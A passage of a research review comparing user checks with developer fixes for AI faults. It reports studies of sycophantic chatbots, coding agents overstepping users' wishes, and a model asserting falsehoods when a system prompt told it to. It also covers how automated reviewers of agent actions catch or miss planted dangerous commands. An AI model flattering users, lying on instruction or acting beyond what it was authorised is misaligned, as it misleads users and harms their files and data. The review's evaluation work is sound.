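Experiments that varied the reasons given for moral advice have had mixed results. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them, including when they believed it came from a moral adviser. But *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted advice that came with bad reasons. Both results could hold if people don't demand reasons but do react to visibly poor ones. That would protect them from clumsy advice, but much less from fluent advice that is wrong.

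### Why "check if it looks wrong" is weak advice

Advice to check suspicious answers can stop only the errors that users suspect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users become suspicious of misleading answers as often as the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* recognised sycophancy, which was 29% of the time. Even if they checked every answer they suspected and 70% of those checks worked, the advice would stop only about 20% of misleading answers. Better instructions on how to check would raise $w$, the share of checks that work, but would not help with the 71% of misleading answers that nobody doubted.

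Users may also distrust correct answers instead of mistaken ones. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic model more than the one that disagreed with them, and the student who was warned about overfitting distrusted the chatbot that was right. People who check only what feels wrong may therefore check unwelcome corrections and miss mistakes they like. This is less of a problem for hallucinations, which are not necessarily pleasing.

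It makes more sense for people to decide whether to check an answer by the kind of question they are asking than by how they feel about the answer. A tenant can decide to look up any notice period before acting on it, however convincing the assistant sounds, and anyone can make a habit of leaving their own opinion out of a question. Cheng gave Stanford similar advice, saying that people should not use AI as a substitute for other people when dealing with personal conflicts. People still have to recognise which kind of question they are asking, but they can do that before they read a persuasive answer.

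If it worked, a standing instruction to the assistant would also spare users from having to be suspicious. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its output with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But one student in *Invisible Saboteurs* had changed ChatGPT's settings to put honesty before validation and reported that it kept validating.

### Whether people can learn to notice

The best counterargument is that people are new to these assistants and may improve with practice. Some users already catch sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who tested ChatGPT on things they already knew, such as the real quality of their own writing, or compared its answers with books, searches and other assistants. One pretended to be a different person to see whether the answer would change. These are good methods,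 but the paper analysed comments from people who had noticed the sycophancy, so it cannot show how many others missed it.

People can also see differences when researchers ask about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and used participants' impressions as part of the evidence that the three behaved as intended. In everyday use, people may therefore miss sycophancy more because nothing prompts them to look for it than because they can't perceive it.

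Experience with chatbots does not seem to be enough on its own for people to notice that an assistant is misleading them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, but they were no more likely to notice its sycophancy. Neither result is firm, because the study had only 24 students, most of them daily users. In Luettgau and colleagues' much larger trial, experienced users were slightly more likely to follow the advice. Practice usually teaches people to spot errors when they later find out which answers were wrong. A programmer finds out when the code fails, but a person who is talked out of apologising by an assistant may never learn that they should have apologised.

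Teaching could supply some of that feedback, and the French school workshop suggests that pupils can become better judges of a chatbot's replies. Cheng and colleagues propose literacy programmes and interface cues that draw attention to sycophancy, but did not test either. One such interface could respond to a user's account of a quarrel twice, the second time as if the other person had written it, and show both replies together. If each reply sided with the supposed writer, the user would see that the support meant little. They would have to read both replies, but would not need to suspect a problem first.

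## What people say they check and what usage records show

A habit of checking AI answers would protect people even when nothing seems wrong, and many people say they have one. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 people who gave a valid answer on checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, while 24% said they checked rarely or never.

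These percentages seem to describe AI users, not the whole public. The question drew 951 replies before the researchers removed irrelevant ones, close to the 950 respondents who had said they used generative AI at least rarely.

### What counts as a check

The question was open-ended, so respondents decided for themselves what checking meant. Some searched the web or opened the sources an assistant had listed, while others read the answer through for grammar, tone or relevance. Only 226 people, or 25%, described comparing the answer with another source, about a third of those who said they check. The true share may be higher, because people don't list everything they do in a sentence or two. Still, 25% is probably a better estimate of how many people verify facts than the 75% who said they check.

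Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The researchers warn that these users may not check an answer if its only errors are hard to spot.

Professionals describe somewhat more verification. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%), but this included setting goals and rewording prompts as well as checking output. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing output with outside sources, a count that seems to include some who relied on their own expertise. Only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

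Lee and colleagues also began by showing participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, to help them recognise it in their own work. But participants could tell from the examples which answers would sound good, so the 59% is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Why people skip it

When people skip checks, it is rarely because they think AI is infallible. In the Google and Ad Council survey, only 2% of respondents said generative AI never makes mistakes, and 70% said it makes them at least sometimes. People who used AI were about as aware of this as people who didn't. Most users therefore already know that "AI can make mistakes", which may be one reason why the standard notice saying so had so little effect in randomised trials.

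Many respondents didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Others thought checking wasted the time AI was supposed to save, and one wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". These are sensible reasons when a mistake would do little harm, and they fit Herley's account of why people ignore security advice.

Trust is a less reliable reason for checking less. Some respondents believed that an AI tool must be right because it draws on the whole internet. Others checked at first but stopped as the answers kept turning out well. Experience of a generally accurate assistant can justify checking less often, but it is weak evidence of how the assistant will do on an unfamiliar subject, where it may be much less accurate.

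Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in workplace use of AI. Participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale, and each additional point was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. That would correspond to a drop from a 60% chance to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, were more likely to report critical thinking. These are correlations, and some of the confidence in AI was probably justified. But they suggest that people who know a subject poorly are less likely to check the output, even though they have the most to gain from checking.

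Some of the workers wanted to check the AI's answers but couldn't. Fifty-eight of the 319 said they had difficulty inspecting the answers, often because they lacked knowledge of the subject. Another 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative explained, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Advice to be careful doesn't change a sales quota, but an employer could lower it. Eleven people said that checking was not part of their job. One was a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text afterwards, a check that a survey of the writer alone would miss.

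Consequences at work can also lead people to check more. A pharmacist who used ChatGPT to write professional development records double-checked them because a mistake could have led to suspension. Someone asking about their own health at home doesn't answer to a regulator, although a mistake may be more serious.

### Which messages people like

The Google and Ad Council researchers also showed respondents short statements that might appear beside an AI answer and let them highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful. About 1.5 people marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful, compared with 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Respondents wanted more detail than even the better statements offered, including which subjects AI handles reliably and how often it is wrong. The researchers advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear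 instructions for checking.

However, people may like a message without changing what they do. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", and the researchers recommend reminding users that the technology is getting better. Such reminders might encourage the trust that led some respondents to stop checking. The survey measured only what people liked, so it cannot show how these messages affect checking. Google also has a commercial interest in reassuring messages.

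The researchers write that they are "cautious of putting too much burden on users" and call for better tools to support verification.

### Who people think should deal with mistakes

People may check answers without thinking that it should be their job. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one of the 24 scenarios, a user asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts, without any warning. Many participants thought that users and the public should help address the risks of generative AI, along with government and industry.

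This is support for sharing the work, not for making users the only safeguard. The cook could read the label on the cereal box and still expect the developer to stop the chatbot from recommending the cereal. Li and colleagues also found that participants knew much more about faults they could see in the output, such as hallucinations, than about choices made during development, such as how companies collect data. People who don't know what a developer could have done differently may ask too little of it.

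Other surveys suggest that people distrust the institutions that might take on the work. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which American adults assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People who expect neither companies nor the government to act may decide to check answers themselves because they lack protection, but this does not mean they consent to lacking it.

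The same survey suggests that studies of users leave out some of the most sceptical people. About half of American adults did not use chatbots at all, and most of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason. Users are therefore likely to be more trusting than the public as a whole. The survey also found that 10% of adults were not sure whether they read AI summaries in search results, and people who don't realise that an AI wrote a text will not apply advice about AI to it.

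### Fact-checking in conversations with Claude

Usage records give much lower figures than surveys. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well. The table compares conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool, with those in which it did not.

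| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined or built on earlier replies | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users checked facts in about one conversation in eleven. When Claude produced an artifact, they checked facts 40% less often (3.7 percentage points) and questioned Claude's reasoning about a fifth less often (3.1 points). They were also more likely to explain their goal, specify a format and ask for revisions in these conversations, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they questioned the result less.

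Anthropic suggests that a polished product may discourage questions because it looks finished. It also notes that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that users may test the product elsewhere. Testing elsewhere is a plausible explanation for code. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 125 of the 319 workers described judging output by clear criteria, such as whether a program ran without errors. A report or letter has no equivalent test that would reveal an invented figure. Because Anthropic groups code and documents together, we cannot tell from its figures whether users check documents less than code.

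In 30% of conversations, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them. Anthropic would like more people to do this and gives "Push back if my assumptions are wrong" as an example. The category also includes requests for Claude to walk through its reasoning first, so users probably asked for disagreement in well under 30% of conversations. But people with a standing instruction in their settings have little reason to repeat it in each chat.

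Anthropic also encourages users to stay in the conversation, because those who refined Claude's replies questioned its reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who didn't. This only weakly supports the advice. Questioning an answer is one way of not accepting the first reply, so the two behaviours overlap almost by definition, and longer conversations give users more chances to do either. The research on starting afresh also suggests that long conversations can make sycophancy worse.

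The 8.7% figure also does not strictly measure verification, because a check appears in a transcript only if the user types something, such as a request for a source or a remark about what they found elsewhere. The figure misses users who look up a claim without mentioning it, and it may count users who consult only Claude, by asking whether it is sure.

### Links that few people open

Browsing records capture some of what people do outside the conversation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examines the Google searches of 900 American adults who let researchers track the pages they visited in March 2025. Google placed an AI summary at the top of the results for 12,593 of the 68,879 searches, and 88% of these summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in just 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

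About 58% of participants, some 520 people, had at least one search that produced a summary. One per cent of 12,593 is about 126 clicks, so even if each came from a different person, about three quarters of those 520 people would have opened no cited source all month. This estimate is rough because Pew rounds its percentages and a person can visit the same results page more than once. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, 119 of 308 participants opened at least one source during eight questions. People seem to click much more when researchers give them a quiz and put the links beside each answer.

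People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because the searches themselves were different. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches of ten words or more and only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop will usually click through to its website, but a sentence may be enough for someone who asks how long to boil an egg.

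The method probably missed some checks. Pew Research Center looked only at the next page each person visited, so it would not count someone who opened a source later. It reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and the results may have changed in between. It also recorded at most three sources for each summary. More importantly, someone who doubted a summary and searched again would count as continuing to use Google, even though searching again is one of the most common ways people say they check. Only 23 of the 319 workers in Lee and colleagues' study mentioned inspecting cited sources, so opening the links in a summary may be an uncommon way to check.

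Even so, people who distrust AI summaries don't seem to respond by reading the sources. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* cites another Pew survey from 2025, in which 46% of people who had seen AI summaries said they didn't trust them. Many may ignore the summary and scroll to the ordinary results, which would protect them from its errors. Those who read it, distrust it and move on may still remember what it said.

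Citations do little to protect readers who stop at the summary, though developers often present them as a way for users to check answers. They can help the few users who open them, and they may make it easier for journalists and researchers to audit the product.

### What determined users try

Some users go much further than any official advice recommends. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* and *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analyse discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. Both papers use the same 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, so they are not independent evidence.

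Several tactics involve the instructions that users save in ChatGPT's settings. One user advised telling it what to do instead of what to avoid, on the theory that mentioning a behaviour prompts it. Another found that instructions beginning with "Be" made ChatGPT blunter than those beginning with "You are". Others had it play a critical character, or asked it what they were overlooking. Noshin and Sultana describe a user who asked for an evaluation of a book through a partner's account, which had no memory of the project. Another user, whom a relative had introduced to several rival chatbots, began pasting each chatbot's answers into the others to make them debate.

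The forum posts do not show how well these methods work, because users judged the results themselves and a chatbot that sounds harsher is not necessarily more accurate. One contributor, whom the researchers call User 6606, reported that new settings had made ChatGPT push back, but elsewhere described switching to Grok, a rival assistant, for its honesty. Having several chatbots debate can expose disagreements, but it fails when they share a fault, such as giving in to pressure.

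Conscientious users can also misapply good advice. One Reddit user suggested rewording a question that mentioned feeling unwell after eating a banana and asked whether bananas cause allergies. The suggested replacement was a neutral request for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. It no longer suggests an answer, but it also leaves out the symptom, so someone having an allergic reaction would get only general information about bananas. The user could have removed the guess about allergies and kept the symptom.

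These tactics can take a lot of work. One user spent several weeks adjusting a prompt before ChatGPT's flattery became tolerable. Another reviewed hundreds of old chats and wrote a package of instructions with different modes for different purposes. Few people would put in this much effort for everyday tasks such as planning meals. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words such as "sycophantic" and "flattery", yet only about 8% of the material concerned custom prompts or instructions, by a rough keyword count.

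Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public, so although their posts are a good source of ideas, they don't reliably show how often people use those ideas. Not all of them want sycophancy removed, either. By the same rough method, positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour were about as common in the discussion as serious concern. Some users valued the reassurance during a mental health crisis or after abuse, and would not want to switch it off.

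Some of these users want more than better prompts. Noshin and Sultana quote them asking for clear notices, limits on use, automatic detection of crises and a visible choice between agreeable and critical modes. Such a choice would spare other users the weeks of trial and error, but a person who enjoys flattery could still choose the agreeable mode.

### How far the surveys and records conflict

Surveys and usage records seem to describe different populations, one careful and the other careless. But they also count different things.

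| Measure | Type of evidence | Counted per | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks AI output at least sometimes | Survey | Person | 75% |
| Always checks AI output | Survey | Person | 13% |
| Describes comparing it with other sources | Survey | Person | 25% |
| Checks facts during a chat with Claude | Usage record | Conversation | 8.7% |
| Opens a source cited in a Google AI summary | Usage record | Visit to a results page | 1% |

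Much of the gap between 75% and 8.7% could come from comparing people with conversations. Suppose every user has an 8.7% chance of checking a fact in any given conversation. The share who have checked at least once after $n$ conversations is

$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^n,$$

which reaches about 75% after 15 conversations. All of these people could truthfully say that they check sometimes, while leaving more than nine in ten conversations unchecked. Real users differ more than this, but the example shows that the two figures can both be correct.

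Users' claims that they always check are harder to reconcile with the records. If 13% of Claude's users checked facts in every conversation, and had as many conversations as other users, the rate of fact-checking would be at least 13% even if nobody else checked. Some of them may check silently or on other websites. The product can record when a user approves an AI agent's actions, but not when they look at a textbook. Others may mean that they always check when it matters, like one respondent who wrote "always" and then excluded familiar subjects.

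People probably also exaggerate how much they check, which would explain part of the gap. Most people know that checking is the responsible answer, and a survey about AI mistakes reminds them of it. One Google researcher, consulting a colleague, also sorted the written answers into categories. The team thought a second coder unnecessary because the answers were short and clear, so how vague replies were classified depends largely on one person's judgement. None of these studies compared what people said with what the same people did, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

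The samples also differ. The Google and Ad Council survey sample matched the American population on age, gender and other characteristics. Anthropic studied users of one product, in several languages, eight months later, and thinks they are probably early adopters who are comfortable with AI. Anthropic also left out brief exchanges, and a manual review of 200 excluded chats found none of the behaviours it was looking for. Including the excluded chats would have lowered the rate of visible checking further.

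A low rate of checking is not necessarily bad, because many conversations, such as those about drafting an email or naming a cat, contain no fact worth looking up. For safety, the important rate is how often people check answers that are wrong and could do harm, and none of these figures measures it. If people were equally likely to check right and wrong answers, and checking a wrong answer caught the error 70% of the time, then checking 8.7% of answers would stop about 6% of errors, checking 25% would stop 17.5%, and checking 75% would stop about 53%. These estimates would understate the harm prevented by people who save their checks for important questions, and may overstate it for people who check only what looks suspicious.

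Researchers could narrow this range with existing technology. The people in Pew's browsing study belong to a survey panel, so they could report how often they check AI summaries and then let researchers see which pages they open after seeing one. If researchers also graded the summaries for accuracy, they could find out whether people look further when a summary is wrong.

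## Comparisons of user review with fixes made by the developer

Approval prompts leave a better record than fact-checks because the product stores the user's answer each time an AI agent asks permission to run a command. The developer can then put the same command through an automated check and compare the two decisions. Anthropic did this in 2026, in the closest thing yet to a direct comparison of a user-side and a developer-side safeguard. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update and Anthropic's training against sycophancy in personal advice also show how much a developer can change for everyone at once, but neither case included a comparison group of users trying to correct the fault themselves.

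### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked before running commands or changing files. The user had to read each command, work out what it would affect, and decide whether the task called for it before approving it. Unless the user had also set up a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the agent can reach, their files had little other protection from a bad command.

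Developers answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day and approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and warns of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

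By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to avoid permission prompts for some commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether.

Users say they review permission requests with varying care. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

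But 76.6% also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If people do examine the dangerous requests closely, skimming the harmless ones would be a sensible way to save effort.

### The planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

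Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' detections had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes human review less useful as a second layer.

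Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue cannot fully explain the misses. Some testers may not have understood what the commands would do, which fewer prompts would not fix.

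Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Developers protecting their own work might do much better than 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the check.

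A high detection rate also has to be judged alongside the rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous action. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a check with these rates would block between four and five harmless actions for every dangerous one. Most false alarms do little harm, because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

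Auto mode's check is weaker at judging whether the user wanted the action at all, which users are well placed to judge themselves. Auto mode allows file reading and edits within the project, and sends riskier actions to a separate model. That model receives the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, so that these cannot sway its decision. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then assesses whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

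Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode's check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

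### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live business database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

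Unlike the testers, these people were working on real projects, but they chose their own mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says the first preview came out in March and general availability followed in July, so anyone using auto mode in May or June was an early adopter. They may have been more skilled than other users, or may have turned it on mainly where little could go wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

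The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in about 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed this much, but without knowing them, the real sessions add only modest support to the experiment.

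Neither comparison accounts for how much more an agent may do once it no longer has to wait for approval. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If people had their agents take eight times as many actions in auto mode, and the same share were dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, so the risk per command alone doesn't show how much harm users will suffer.

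### When people review better

In an independent experiment, people with no software background did much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

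Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's 18 prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Claude Code's users see dozens of technical commands, nearly all of them harmless. Yan also counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if a user might reasonably welcome it. Most participants who had to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is far less harmful than approving a command that destroys files.

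In another group, a model reviewed the actions and sent only some to the participant for approval. It sent all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them, so this group blocked slightly less overreach than participants who reviewed every action. The prompts used the same neutral wording and didn't warn participants that the model had found a problem. If the model had blocked the actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

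A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but it still shows that giving people more settings does not guarantee them more protection.

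Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts, and the user can edit, approve or reject the plan. Users who asked for a small repair can see that a plan to rewrite the whole program is wrong, even if they cannot judge the commands that would carry it out.

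The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design or have changed their minds, and Anthropic did not plant bad plans to see how many people would notice. People who use Plan Mode may also be those who most want to review the work. Even a sensible plan can lead to a harmful command that nobody foresaw when approving the plan, so someone or something still has to check the individual actions.

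Some users supervise agents by watching them work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Interrupting makes better use of a person's attention than approving every step, but it works only while the person is watching, not when an agent is left running overnight.

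Automation can also reduce the number of decisions people face so that they can consider each one properly. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions, which left the user with three decisions instead of 720. However, the reviewer missed almost 10% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

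### The GPT-4o rollback

When OpenAI released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, no permission prompt warned ChatGPT users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

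OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval misled OpenAI again before the launch. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theoretical concern that ratings may not correct a fault that people enjoy.

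Users could have tried to reduce the sycophancy themselves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions custom instructions, which let people tell the model how to behave, and anyone could have asked more neutral questions or switched to another assistant. But OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little reason to look for a new fault that weekend. Neutral wording also would not have helped someone who wanted affirmation. If each of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT weekly had spent one minute writing a custom instruction, the total would have been more than eight million hours.

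OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These fixes reached users who had never noticed a problem, including those who liked being flattered.

Users helped bring about this fix, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. Reporting a fault is a much more efficient use of their effort than working around it, because a few people's complaints can lead to a fix for everyone. This only works if the developer reads the complaints and acts on them.

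The rollback was also an unusually easy fix because OpenAI had a better version from the week before. A rollback could not fix hallucination or everyday sycophancy in the same way, since no earlier model is free of them. The company's two accounts give no sycophancy rate for either version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI's central control of the model let it correct the fault for all users in a day, but had also let the fault reach all of them within two days.

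OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its release. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article, described continuing efforts to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

### Training against sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A Claude model graded the replies on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

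Relationships were the subject of 12% of the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore concentrated on them, even though sycophancy was more common in conversations about spirituality. A typical failure was agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

People challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. The pushback may not have caused the whole difference, because people may argue most about subjects on which Claude is already inclined to agree. But the pattern matches the experiments in which models abandoned correct answers when challenged.

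Anthropic made training material from these patterns by creating artificial conversations in which people criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

To test the new models, Anthropic gave them parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and presented the earlier replies as the new model's own. This makes it harder for a model to change course. In this test, Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and there was also improvement on other subjects.

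Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had failed, so the drop from 25% to 12.5% does not show that the rate halved in everyday relationship conversations. If Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, the test concentrated on its particular weaknesses, which would make its successor look better by comparison. Much else also changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

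A careful user might gain as much from asking neutral questions as from a developer's fix, but the AI Security Institute's experiment used a different measure of sycophancy, so comparing the two studies cannot show which works better.

Later assessments of Claude point to further progress, though not on every measure. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but cautions about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that training against flattery can overshoot. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew was false, if it judged the harm to be low. Such obedience to the system prompt's author is different from flattering the user,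 but either could mislead the user.

Across the industry, developers seem to have had more success with invented references. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian article by Губайловский, describes a Stanford University study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that grew worse.

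That can be true of models in general while Claude improves at relationship advice. The contrast between the two faults is also plausible, because software can detect a fake reference more easily than undue agreement, and users dislike finding fake references.

### What the fixes leave to people

In these studies, people did worst at spotting a rare dangerous command among many technical prompts. They did better with a few plainly described actions, and they objected most readily to plans. This is a good reason for developers to check individual commands automatically and to ask users about goals, plans and the few actions on which their wishes are unclear. The case for developers fixing sycophancy is less direct and rests mainly on how many people such a fix reaches, because neither the rollback nor the guidance study compared a developer's fix with anything users did.

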